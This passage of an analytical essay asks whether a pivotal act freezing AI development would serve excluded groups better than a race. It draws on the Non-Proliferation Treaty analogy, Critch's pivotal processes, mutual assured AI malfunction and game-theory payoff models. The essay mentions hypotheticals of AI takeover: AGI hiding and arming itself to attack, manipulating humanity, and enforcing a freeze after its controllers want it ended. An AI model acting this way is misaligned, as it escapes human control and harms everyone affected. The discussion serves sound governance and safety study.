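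*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the United States and Russia still hold about 83 per cent of the 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles. The other seven nuclear-armed states have roughly 1,650 between them, including China's 620 or so. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but SIPRI calculates that even if it had 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of the present American or Russian stockpile.

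The NPT preserved an advantage in one kind of weapon, but states could still rise or fall in most other ways. The Soviet Union broke apart in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of warheads. West Germany and Japan became two of the world's largest economies without any. Britain and France kept their bombs but still lost most of what remained of their empires.

### Whether the excluded states did better

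The states without the bomb did worse than the five that kept it, but many of them may have done better than they would have in an unchecked arms race. In the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. According to Asterisk, he thought many others could follow as the cost fell. Four of the eight never built a bomb, and South Africa built a few but dismantled them. Today nine states have nuclear weapons.

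The treaty is only part of the reason for this. American protection gave Germany and Japan a strong reason not to build a bomb, and bombs were still expensive. But the forecast is a reminder that a state deciding whether to build one had to consider what its neighbours would do. A bomb might have made Sweden safer, but not necessarily if several of its neighbours had bombs too.

Brazil and Argentina show how an excluded state could benefit. Both abstained in the 1968 UN vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and each later ran a nuclear programme that worried the other. Around 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and they later joined the NPT. They don't have the status of nuclear-weapon states, but neither has to fear the other having a bomb. India's situation was different because China already had the bomb, so the same freeze would have left India exposed to a nuclear-armed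 rival.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia later invaded. The discussion of *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post comparing the plan to an AI pause, draws the lesson that guarantees are worthless to a state without nuclear weapons, but also notes that keeping the warheads would not immediately have given Ukraine a usable deterrent. Even so, the assurances depended on the good faith of Russia, which had kept its own nuclear weapons.

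The nuclear record supports fairly well the claim that a freeze helps incumbents keep their rank. It gives less support to the idea that the states left behind lose overall, because many of them would otherwise have had more nuclear-armed neighbours.

### How AI differs

Several recent proposals would adapt the NPT to AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the treaty and its inspectorate one of the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the treaty's bargain of conditional access as a possible model, but warns that AI develops much faster than diplomacy and that companies might capture the institution. Hatz describes a scheme called "Chips for Peace", under which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that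 stayed out. Critics say such clubs risk dividing the world into those with the technology and those without, as the nuclear regime did.

Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, that it has no scarce input as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium, and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance. By contrast, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and having even an old one changes how other states treat that state.

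Exclusion from advanced AI could harm a country more than exclusion from nuclear weapons. A country could give up the bomb and still have good hospitals, productive factories and a modern army. If it had to give up advanced AI, all three might suffer. Negotiators could reduce the loss with an equivalent of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that gave excluded countries access to the leader's models. But that access would be less secure than having a reactor on their own soil, because a company can cut off access to a model in a foreign data centre within minutes.

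Controls on AI would leak, which would help the excluded states. Horowitz and Kahn cite the large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expect Chinese companies to eventually reproduce more of the supply chain. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. These leaks would shorten the leader's advantage, but they would also make the freeze less effective at preventing a catastrophe.

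A frozen gap in AI capability could be more serious than a gap in warheads, because AI may keep gaining strategic value as it improves. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can survive an attack and strike back, so China can deter the United States with a much smaller arsenal. They see no obvious point at which AI's value would level off. If there is none, a developer frozen at 80 percent of the leader's capability could be at a disadvantage in every field where better AI helps.

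Horowitz and Kahn make an exception for superintelligence, which they call an unproven concept. It might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, and AI would then be all-or-nothing, as the bomb is. This exception is the case that matters most here, because a pivotal act requires an AI that can do what no rival's AI can do. Their objections are therefore stronger against an NPT for ordinary AI than against comparing a pivotal act with the American nuclear monopoly of 1946.

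### A freeze without a bargain

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946 and still put its plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, to a vote at the United Nations. The executor of a pivotal act could skip the vote and start with the plan's first stage, in which its rivals stop and it keeps its weapon. Nothing would then oblige it to move on to the last stage, in which it gives the weapon up.

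States without nuclear weapons had bargaining power in 1968 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was worth little unless they signed it. They used it to obtain a right to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV), a commitment to negotiate disarmament (Article VI), and an original limit of 25 years. India could refuse to sign, and any state that did sign can leave on three months' notice. Rivals facing a pivotal act have no such bargaining power because they can't refuse to take part or withdraw later.

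Any compensation from an executor would depend on its goodwill. Even the five nuclear-weapon states, which made their promises in a treaty and have to defend their record at regular conferences, have not carried out Article VI.

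## Whether any freeze is better than a race

An executor that gives its rivals nothing may still leave them better off. If the race would have ended in human extinction, a freeze saves the lives of even those who gain least from it, and it would be strange for them to refuse it because someone else gained more. Someone who makes this argument can accept that the executor and the incumbents gain most but deny that this matters much.

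### The survival reply

Yudkowsky asks for very little from a pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he would accept an AGI that performed the task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He would accept that risk because he thinks an AGI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who accepts those odds would not object to a freeze because it left the wrong company owning the chips.

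Other defenders have made the same point more bluntly in online discussions. One, who is normally close to anarchism, thought it an easy trade if most people lost only their GPUs, and was willing to accept Orwellian surveillance for AI alone. Another said that people who rule out pivotal acts because they sound extreme are treating an extreme-sounding strategy as worse than extinction. Their opponents feared a stable totalitarian regime and preferred to bet on the many futures in which Yudkowsky's predictions are wrong.

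*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a reason to prefer a freeze to a race without assuming that AI is misaligned. Anyone who owns an AGI that can improve itself could tell it to hide, build automated factories and develop weapons until it was ready to attack. The paper compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, with more players joining all the time. A handful of governments might survive it for a while, as nine nuclear states have so far, but probably not indefinitely. The author also worries that the worst owner would strike first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. A freeze might then save the losers from permanent rule by somebody vicious, as well as from extinction.

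A commenter objected to this argument, reasoning that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act should be feasible too, because the winner must also stop anyone from building a new AI that could displace it. The author answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. But if the commenter is right, a race may well end in a one-sided freeze anyway, imposed by whoever is most willing to attack.

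### Three different races

Whether the people left behind gain from a freeze depends on which race it replaces.

If the race would have killed everyone and the freeze really would prevent that, the argument that any freeze is better because people survive is very hard to rebut. The only exception is a freeze so oppressive that its victims would rather be dead.

When President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, he had in mind a race that one party wins. He told journalists that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The likely winner of such a race gives up a great deal under a freeze unless it is the executor, but a country that was going to lose gives up little and might even do better if the executor only wanted to police AI.

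If the race would have spread AI widely and safely, the people left behind lose most from a freeze. They would have had good AI of their own, but instead they live with somebody else's monopoly. Premise 3, that stopping AI closes a route by which weaker parties could have improved their position, is about this kind of race.

Defenders of pivotal acts tend to compare the freeze with extinction, while critics compare it with widespread prosperity. Neither comparison is wrong, but each assumes an answer to the main factual question, which is how the race would end. If the argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is right, the race that would treat weaker parties most fairly, by putting powerful AGI in many hands, might also be among the most likely to kill them.

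*Against racing to AGI* gives some reasons to doubt that one party would win outright. If AI improves in many small steps, the leader might dominate a competitor fifteen steps behind but not one that is only one step behind. Keeping such a long lead would be hard, since AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. States that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, which would make a single winner less likely but would not be a peaceful way for AI to spread.

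### Many users and few owners

The evidence so far is that the use of AI spreads quickly while its ownership stays concentrated. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* collects some figures on this. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and passed a billion monthly users in June. Google's Gemini grew from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million over a similar period, and Meta reported a billion for its own assistant. In 2025, Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week.

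A teacher in a poor country can therefore use AI that no company had a few years ago. But all four of these companies are American. Many Europeans use AI, but few of its owners are European. Landemore also cites a forecast, *Europe 2031*, that gives Europe only 5 per cent of the world's computing power and one frontier laboratory.

The economics of AI helps explain the pattern. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that an AI system costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy. Cheap copying lets a company serve millions of people, and the high cost of development keeps most competitors out. Use also generates data that can improve the system, so a leading firm may pull further ahead. Zeytoon-Nejad expects these advantages to contribute to market concentration, but the essay is mostly theory and does not measure whether AI has made incomes more or less equal.

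AI could lower people's wages even as it gives them access to better services. Zeytoon-Nejad describes AI as synthetic labour, which firms can copy almost instantly and run without rest. A translator might get excellent free medical advice from a chatbot but lose most of her income to it. Among workers who keep their jobs, those who use AI well may outcompete the rest. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, named mass job displacement among the risks of much more powerful AI.

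A general halt might suit the translator, since she would keep the chatbot she already has and face no better one. An act that melted every GPU would also take away her chatbot, though it might bring back some of her customers. A company about to overtake the leader would lose from either. *Against racing to AGI* mentions the argument that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can train on the leader's outputs. But this mainly helps followers who already have chips and engineers, so capability can spread from one rich company to others without reaching anyone poor.

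On this evidence, premise 3 is fairly plausible for rival developers and much less plausible for ordinary workers and poor countries. People often cite evidence that AI concentrates wealth as a reason to distrust the leading companies, but it also suggests that those who own little would lose less from a freeze.

### A choice between dangers

The survival reply presents a choice between inequality and death, but a one-sided freeze has lethal dangers of its own. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

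- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- Somebody uses an aligned AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop an enemy from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand control to AI systems under competitive pressure, even though each system does as its owner intends.

The paper argues that a race makes all of these risks more likely and that alignment by itself removes only the first. A successful pivotal act would stop rivals from building a misaligned AGI and would relieve much of the competitive pressure. But the executor could still use its aligned AGI to dominate everyone, and a state that saw the act coming would have a strong reason to attack first.

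*Misalignment or misuse?* describes a tradeoff between the first two dangers. The better an AI follows its controllers' wishes, the less likely it is to seize power for itself, but the more useful it is to controllers who want power. The paper treats this tradeoff as a matter of degree. In principle, developers could align an AI with the interests of everyone it affects, or align it just enough to prevent a takeover without making it fully obedient to its controllers.

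The paper also distinguishes static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its controllers' current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change as theirs do. An executor with a statically aligned AI that wanted only to prevent dangerous projects would have trouble using it for conquest later, but the AI might keep enforcing the freeze after everyone wanted it to end. A dynamically aligned AI would stop when told to, but it would also obey if its controllers became greedy. The people left behind would probably be safer with a statically aligned AI at the start of the freeze and a dynamically aligned one at the end.

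*Against racing to AGI* scores the possible outcomes for two competing states, though only the order of the scores is meant to matter. If both hold back, each gets 5. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A rival under a one-sided freeze is in much the same position as the state that holds back alone, so by these scores it would do better in a race than under the freeze.

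However, the paper concedes in a footnote that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, and its scores leave this out. Including it could have pushed the score for a mutual race below 0, and the rival should then have preferred the freeze. So the survival reply depends on how likely extinction is and how much worse it is than an adversary's dominance. With or without this change to the scores, mutual restraint ranks first, even for the state that could have raced alone.

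### When a group prefers the freeze

A simple formula shows how the size of a group's share and the risk of the race combine. Let F be the total value of the world under a freeze, and R its total value after a race that ends well. A group gets a share s of F or a share t of R. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and for now a catastrophe counts as zero. The group prefers the freeze if

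s·F > (1 − p)·t·R

Dividing by t·R and rearranging gives the level of risk above which the group prefers the freeze:

p > 1 − (s·F)/(t·R)

Suppose the total value is 100 under the freeze (F) and 150 after a race that ends well (R), because such a race produces better AI and more wealth. If the executor would get 50% of the value under the freeze and 30% after the race, it gets 50 from the freeze and at most 45 from the race. It therefore prefers the freeze even if the race is perfectly safe.

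An excluded group would get a 0.2 share under the freeze, worth 20, and a 0.3 share after the race, worth 45 if all goes well. It prefers the freeze only if p, the probability that the race goes badly and leaves it with nothing, is above 1 − 20/45, or about 56 per cent.

The freeze is worth more to the world than the race once p exceeds 1 − 100/150, or about 33 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the race has an expected value of 135 and the freeze is worth only 100, but the executor still prefers the freeze because it gets 50 instead of 40.5. If p is 40 per cent, the freeze is better for the world but still worse for the excluded group, which gets 20 instead of 27. The executor could give the group the missing 7 and remain well ahead, but nothing obliges it to.

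Whether the excluded group prefers the freeze depends on how the race would end. If one party would win and leave the group a share of 0.05, the group gets at most 7.5 from the race and prefers the freeze at any p. If the group thinks this outcome and the wider spread are equally likely, its expected share is 0.175, and it prefers the freeze once p exceeds about 24 per cent.

The executor's preference can change too. A leader that expected to win the race outright, with a share of 0.8, would get 120 if the race went well. It would prefer the freeze only if p were above about 58 per cent, so it might refuse to freeze AI when nearly everybody else wanted it to.

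### Counting catastrophe as a loss

Counting a catastrophe as zero makes sense if F and R include everything that people value. But it is tempting to think of them as wealth and power, and then the formula treats being dead as no worse than being alive and owning nothing. To correct this, let V be the value that a group puts on surviving at all, whatever its share. It gets V under the freeze, and after the race only if there is no catastrophe:

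s·F + V > (1 − p)·(t·R + V)

This is the same as counting the catastrophe as a loss of V. The excluded group prefers the freeze if p exceeds 25/(45 + V). Raising V from 0 to 50 lowers this threshold from 56 per cent to 26 per cent. With V at 500 it is under 5 per cent, so a group that cares far more about survival than about its share should accept a very unequal freeze to avoid a fairly small risk of catastrophe.

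The calculation still assumes that the freeze is perfectly safe, but the executor's AI might be misaligned, the pivotal act might start a nuclear war, or a secret project might escape the freeze. If the freeze itself ends in catastrophe with probability q, the left side of the formula must be multiplied by 1 − q. The table gives the lowest risk from the race at which each party prefers the freeze, for q of zero and 20 per cent.

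| Value of survival, V | Excluded group, safe freeze | Excluded group, 20% risk | Executor, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 64% | 11% |
| 50 | 26% | 41% | 16% |
| 500 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |

As survival comes to matter more, the two parties' thresholds converge, until both prefer the freeze whenever it is less likely to kill them than the race. The survival reply is strongest here, because unequal shares hardly affect the decision. But the decision then depends on how safe the act itself is. Yudkowsky can accept an act with nearly a 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people because he thinks the alternative is almost certain death. Someone who puts the risk of death from the race at 10 per cent could agree with him about the value of survival and still find that act far too dangerous.

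### Whose estimate of the risk

The executor has to estimate p before it acts, and everyone else bears the consequences. One defender of pivotal acts treated this as an ordinary decision in which a team compares the risk that its own AI is unaligned with the risk that somebody else builds an unaligned one while the team waits. The defender asked whether there was any reason to think that teams would be systematically biased in making this comparison.

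The executor's gain gives it a reason to act that doesn't depend on the danger. In the first example it prefers a safe freeze whether p is 1 per cent or 90, so the excluded group can't infer anything about p from its decision to act. Even an honest executor has little incentive to look for mistakes in an estimate that supports what it already wants to do. If several developers can act, the one with the highest estimate of the danger will probably act first, even if all the others think it is wrong.

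Support from a party that would lose from the freeze is much better evidence. If the excluded group in the first example asks for the freeze, it must believe that p is above 56 per cent or that survival is worth much more than its share. The group could still be mistaken, but the prospect of getting richer from the freeze would not have biased it.

Self-interest can also make a developer underestimate the danger. Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. Altman was explaining his company's approach to safety guardrails, and accepting "some bad things" is very different from accepting extinction. But a company that expects a large share of R has an incentive to tolerate risks that fall mostly on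 people who expect a small share.

The public seems to want AI to slow down. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites a poll in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Most of these people would gain nothing as executors, so their view is partly disinterested evidence. But few of them can judge the technical risk, and no pollster asked whether they would accept a freeze that left one company with the only powerful AI. As Americans, they might also expect to do better under a freeze than people elsewhere.

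### Better freezes

Suppose the excluded group is right to think that p is 60 per cent. Counting catastrophe as zero again, it gets 20 from the one-sided freeze and 18 from the race, so it should prefer the freeze. But it would get 30 under a ceiling that left it with a share of 0.3. The survival reply therefore shows that the one-sided freeze is better than the race, but gives no reason to choose it over the ceiling.

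The survival reply can justify whatever advantage an executor needs to keep the freeze in place, but not a monopoly on AI services, or private research that the executor forbids to everyone else, if the freeze would hold without them. If a captain rescues a drowning woman and demands her house in return, she is still better off than if he had sailed past. She might well owe him for the fuel, but few people would conclude that the price was fair or that she should have no say in it.

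A defender of a one-sided freeze can answer that there may be no time for anything better. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups with AGI will attempt a pivotal act before others catch up, even if it is risky. If a rival is going to finish a lethal system next week, a one-sided freeze and a race may be the only options. But the options left by then depend partly on what people did in the years before. A developer that could have worked on a fairer freeze and chose not to has a weak claim that it had no alternative.

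### An act that only informs

One proposal for a gentler pivotal act would let the public decide whether to restrict AI and the hardware it runs on. A developer would build an aligned AI on the verge of superintelligence. The AI would harmlessly demonstrate its abilities, explain that the next such system might kill everyone and that regulation could prevent this, and then switch itself off.

An executor that melts GPUs has to keep suppressing people who want to build new ones, but people who understood the danger might accept limits willingly. An executor that only informed people of the danger would give up most of its advantage, and governments could then choose a ceiling or a general halt instead of having a one-sided freeze forced on them.

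Yudkowsky had rejected a weaker version of the idea in *AGI Ruin*. He imagined using GPT-4 to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and said this would not stop the next developer from destroying the world a few months later. A live demonstration by a near-superintelligence would be far harder to ignore than good posts, but it might also convince a government that it needs such a system before its enemies have one. And an AI able to persuade most of humanity could do so by manipulating people, in which case they would not really be making the decision themselves.

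The demonstration must be likelier to succeed for the excluded group to prefer it to the one-sided freeze when the race is more dangerous or the group values survival more. Suppose success brings the ceiling, worth 30 to the group, and failure brings back the race. If p is 60 per cent and catastrophe counts as zero, the demonstration needs more than a one in six chance of working. If p is 90 per cent, it needs about a 61 per cent chance. If p is 60 per cent and the group values survival at 500, it needs about a 97 per cent chance, because failure risks far more than a fairer share adds.

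These figures treat the two acts as alternatives. An executor could instead inform the public first and use force only if that failed. The excluded group would then risk much less by waiting, as long as the executor was still ahead when it needed to use force. But the demonstration would show every rival what the executor could do, and some might respond by speeding up.

### Asking the public beforehand

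People could also decide on the terms of a freeze before anyone was able to impose one. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that the others will. The scores at the end of *Against racing to AGI* have the same structure.

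In such a game, the players need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness all parties believe. Evaluators whom the labs bring in, and who apply the labs' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

Landemore's August essay sets out a more detailed, three-stage plan for consulting the public. In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people all over the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would produce a draft constitution within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The final document would not be legally binding, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over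 decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

Company-run public deliberation already works on a small scale. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to deliberate online about bullying in virtual reality. But an unfavorable outcome would have done Meta little harm, whereas the leading AI companies would have much more to lose from a consultation on whether they should keep their lead. Landemore also accepts that neither the companies' users nor their models represent humanity well. The people a freeze would leave furthest behind are among the least likely to have access to a chatbot.

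An assembly would be poor at estimating p. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, assemblies usually lack the specialised knowledge needed to work out what went wrong in a technical incident, and giving them the details may itself be dangerous. They also have difficulty choosing a response to an emergency, because they often have to decide fast. An assembly could, however, develop norms about safety and responsibility.

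An assembly is better suited to deciding the other terms in the formula. No expert can tell people how much inequality they should accept for a given reduction in the risk of death, or which advantages an executor may keep. An assembly could set these limits in advance, and officials could apply them once the evidence of danger was strong enough. If the assembly included people from the countries likely to lose, its support for a freeze would also be better evidence than the executor's.

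A developer about to act could ignore the assembly. A published standard would still make it harder to claim afterwards that the people excluded had no objection, and it would give governments something to agree on if they wanted to stop the developer or bargain with it. Yudkowsky's complaint also applies here, because a declaration can't shut down a data centre. The assembly can improve the terms of a freeze only if someone with the power to enforce a freeze is willing to be bound by those terms.

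## Whether the prospect of a one-sided freeze speeds up the race

A plan to end the race with a freeze could make the race more dangerous in the meantime. If developers and governments expect whoever builds the most powerful AI to stop everyone else, each has another reason to get there first and may take more risks to do so. The survival reply doesn't account for this added danger because it assumes the race is equally dangerous whether or not people expect a freeze.

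### From an intention to a race

Andrew Critch made this case in 2022 against laboratories that intend to shut down all the others by force. He counted as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A laboratory might destroy its competitors' data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with campaigns to have them closed by law, or show that it could do such things and threaten to. His argument runs roughly as follows:

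1. A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. They cooperate badly with outsiders, and as the team grows they start to distrust one another.
2. Staff leave for other companies, and news of the plan leaves with them.
3. Rivals become afraid. They could lose any influence over the future, including the chance to try their own ideas about safety, and an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them.
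4. The contest becomes winner-takes-all, so rivals try to get there first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own.
5. Everyone takes more risks and spends less effort on safety. The planners do too, because once they have the technology they feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the head of such a laboratory would have reason to fear the laboratory's own staff, because people willing to attack other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

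The third and fourth steps depend on who gains. If developers cared only about avoiding extinction and trusted one another's competence, the one in second place would help the leader finish. One defender of pivotal acts similarly expected that if most developers came to believe in such acts, they would mostly cooperate and would race only against people who rejected caution altogether. A critic answered that the race already seems to be driven by the thought that somebody else will finish first and botch it.

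The critic's answer also weakens Critch's argument, because if developers already fear one another this much, announcing an intention to freeze AI development adds less to that fear. Critch was relieved that no leading laboratory had adopted the idea, and the race accelerated over the next four years even though none publicly did. A race can clearly be dangerous without a planned freeze, though such a plan could still make it worse.

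### Who holds the off switch

Critch objected to AI developers being the ones who plan to build the hardware-destroying technology, not to the technology itself. He thought humanity should develop it, for example as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and keep it for emergencies such as an AGI that had leaked onto the internet.

He accepted that somebody would have to stop unsafe projects but denied that the first developer had to do it. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and they can then help regulate the technology.

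Rivals will expect a developer that holds the off switch to spare its own AI. A body with no AI of its own could shut down the leader as readily as any other developer, and a company would gain no control over the switch by getting ahead. But governments are only partly neutral. A switch held by the American government might reassure the second-best American laboratory, but it would hardly reassure a Chinese one.

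Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions together bring about the change that a pivotal act would impose. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment apparently running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world. In a pivotal process, several states and companies would design the emitters and install them in their own territories, so nobody would have to fear one party controlling the whole network.

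### Whether institutions would act in time

Yudkowsky thought it plainly impossible that humanity would build Critch's emergency switch. He suggested that Critch first try something that should be far easier, getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in the lab. Replying to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague.

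This is a fair criticism of the immune system. Another commenter asked what would happen if the network were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. Unless those countries had already agreed to it, firing an emitter there would look much like an attack. A process that left out the strongest rivals would therefore frighten them about as much as a pivotal act would.

Rob Bensinger was more open to pivotal processes but did not want people to rule out pivotal acts. He expected the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless someone intervened. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and each extra partner or procedure to slow them further. He argued that even people who see only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should not make the idea harder to discuss. He also suggested a less destructive act: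 using AGI to create fast-running emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then watch the world's AI projects and intervene locally.

In another exchange, Bensinger guessed that people would have perhaps one year, or at best five, between the first AI to match top scientists and the point at which no human could keep up. He thought most hopes for governance need something more like fifty years. A respondent objected that arms control can move faster. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972, while New START took about two years. But New START built on earlier treaties, and an AI agreement would have none to build on.

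Events in 2026 give Critch some support, since leading developers asked for help slowing down well before any of them could have melted the world's GPUs. But the White House's voluntary accord is closer to what Yudkowsky and Bensinger would have predicted.

Neither of them really refuted the claim that an intended freeze makes the race worse. If they are right about institutions, the act may be justified even if it worsens the race. Another commenter challenged Critch's claim directly, arguing that a developer with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do. The AGI would talk the developer out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one, so the developer's earlier attitude should not affect anyone's behaviour. This would reassure rivals only if they trusted the AGI to weigh their interests, because an AGI aligned with its owner might recommend the act that was best for its owner.

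### States that would strike first

A government that expects someone to freeze its AI development has options besides racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that uses AI to seek a monopoly on power can expect its rivals to disable the project. They have a motive because a state with a superintelligence might dominate them, or destroy them if it lost control of it.

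The attacks could escalate in stages. Barnett and Scher list cyberattacks, the poisoning of AI models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade countries to avoid provocative projects. *Against racing to AGI* points out that such deterrence would slow both sides down. In a race, each side's effort instead speeds up the other.

A developer preparing a one-sided freeze is making the sort of bid that MAIM is meant to defeat. It may sincerely want only to police AI, but a rival government cannot check this. That government would want to strike before the freeze, while the developer was still vulnerable. The developer would then want to hide its progress, protect its data centres and finish quickly.

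Those precautions would make deterrence less stable. According to Barnett and Scher, each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, states would have only the threat of missiles left. A laboratory secured against hackers might therefore become a target for bombing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons why states might not start a preventive war over AI, though it acknowledges that they have started such wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research. The danger would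 be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. States might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The risk of an attack on an executor would therefore probably rise just as it was preparing to act.

*Superintelligence Strategy* classes an AI pause, a strategic monopoly and the Baruch Plan as too much control. It would allow superintelligence to be developed slowly under joint supervision, with the benefits shared by negotiation, once relations between the great powers had improved. Until then, MAIM mainly protects states that can sabotage others' projects.

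### A model of racing and pausing

Whether a state should race depends on what it expects to lose by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theory model to find out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest.

The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. A pause does not end the contest. One state still builds superintelligence eventually, but a state that has paused does so safely, while a state that has raced loses control of it with a probability of 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. There are three possible outcomes:

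- A state that wins safely gets 1.
- A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- If the winner loses control, both states get −C, where C is the cost of the catastrophe. C can be greater than 1.

Let s be the probability that the winner keeps control, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The expected payoff of state i against state j is

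P(i wins) · [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) · [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If one state races while the other pauses, the effect is the same as adding 0.15 to the racing state's lead. When the two are level and σ is 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.

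The table gives one state's expected payoffs when the two states are level and C is 1, which means a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.

| Choices | Winner takes all (W = 1) | Loser keeps something (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | 0.27 |

When the winner takes all, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0.28, although each would have had 0.50 if both had paused. When the loser keeps 0.3, a state whose rival pauses does slightly better by pausing too, so a mutual pause is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, so each state still needs some assurance that the other will pause.

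### What the winner's advantage does

The general condition for a state to pause when its rival pauses is

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) · (1 − e^(−B)) · (1 − P) − 1

Here s is 0.85, B is (1 − s)/σ, and P is the state's chance of winning if both pause. For level states with σ at 0.1, the threshold for C is about 2.59W − 1. When W is 1, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When W is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.8. When W is below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even if C is zero.

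The threshold for a state to pause while its rival races is much higher, about 8.9 with W at 1 and 5.9 with W at 0.7. Roussel and colleagues call the region where neither state will pause "Preemption", the region where each will pause if the other does "Trust", and the region where both pause regardless "Safe Harmony".

In a fourth region, "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and W is 1. The frontrunner is so likely to win that it pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard has only a 5 per cent chance of winning if both pause, but 18 per cent if it races alone, so it races unless C is at least 3.9. If W were 0.7, it would pause once C reached about 2.5. A responsible leader can therefore still face a reckless challenger, partly because the challenger expects so little if it loses.

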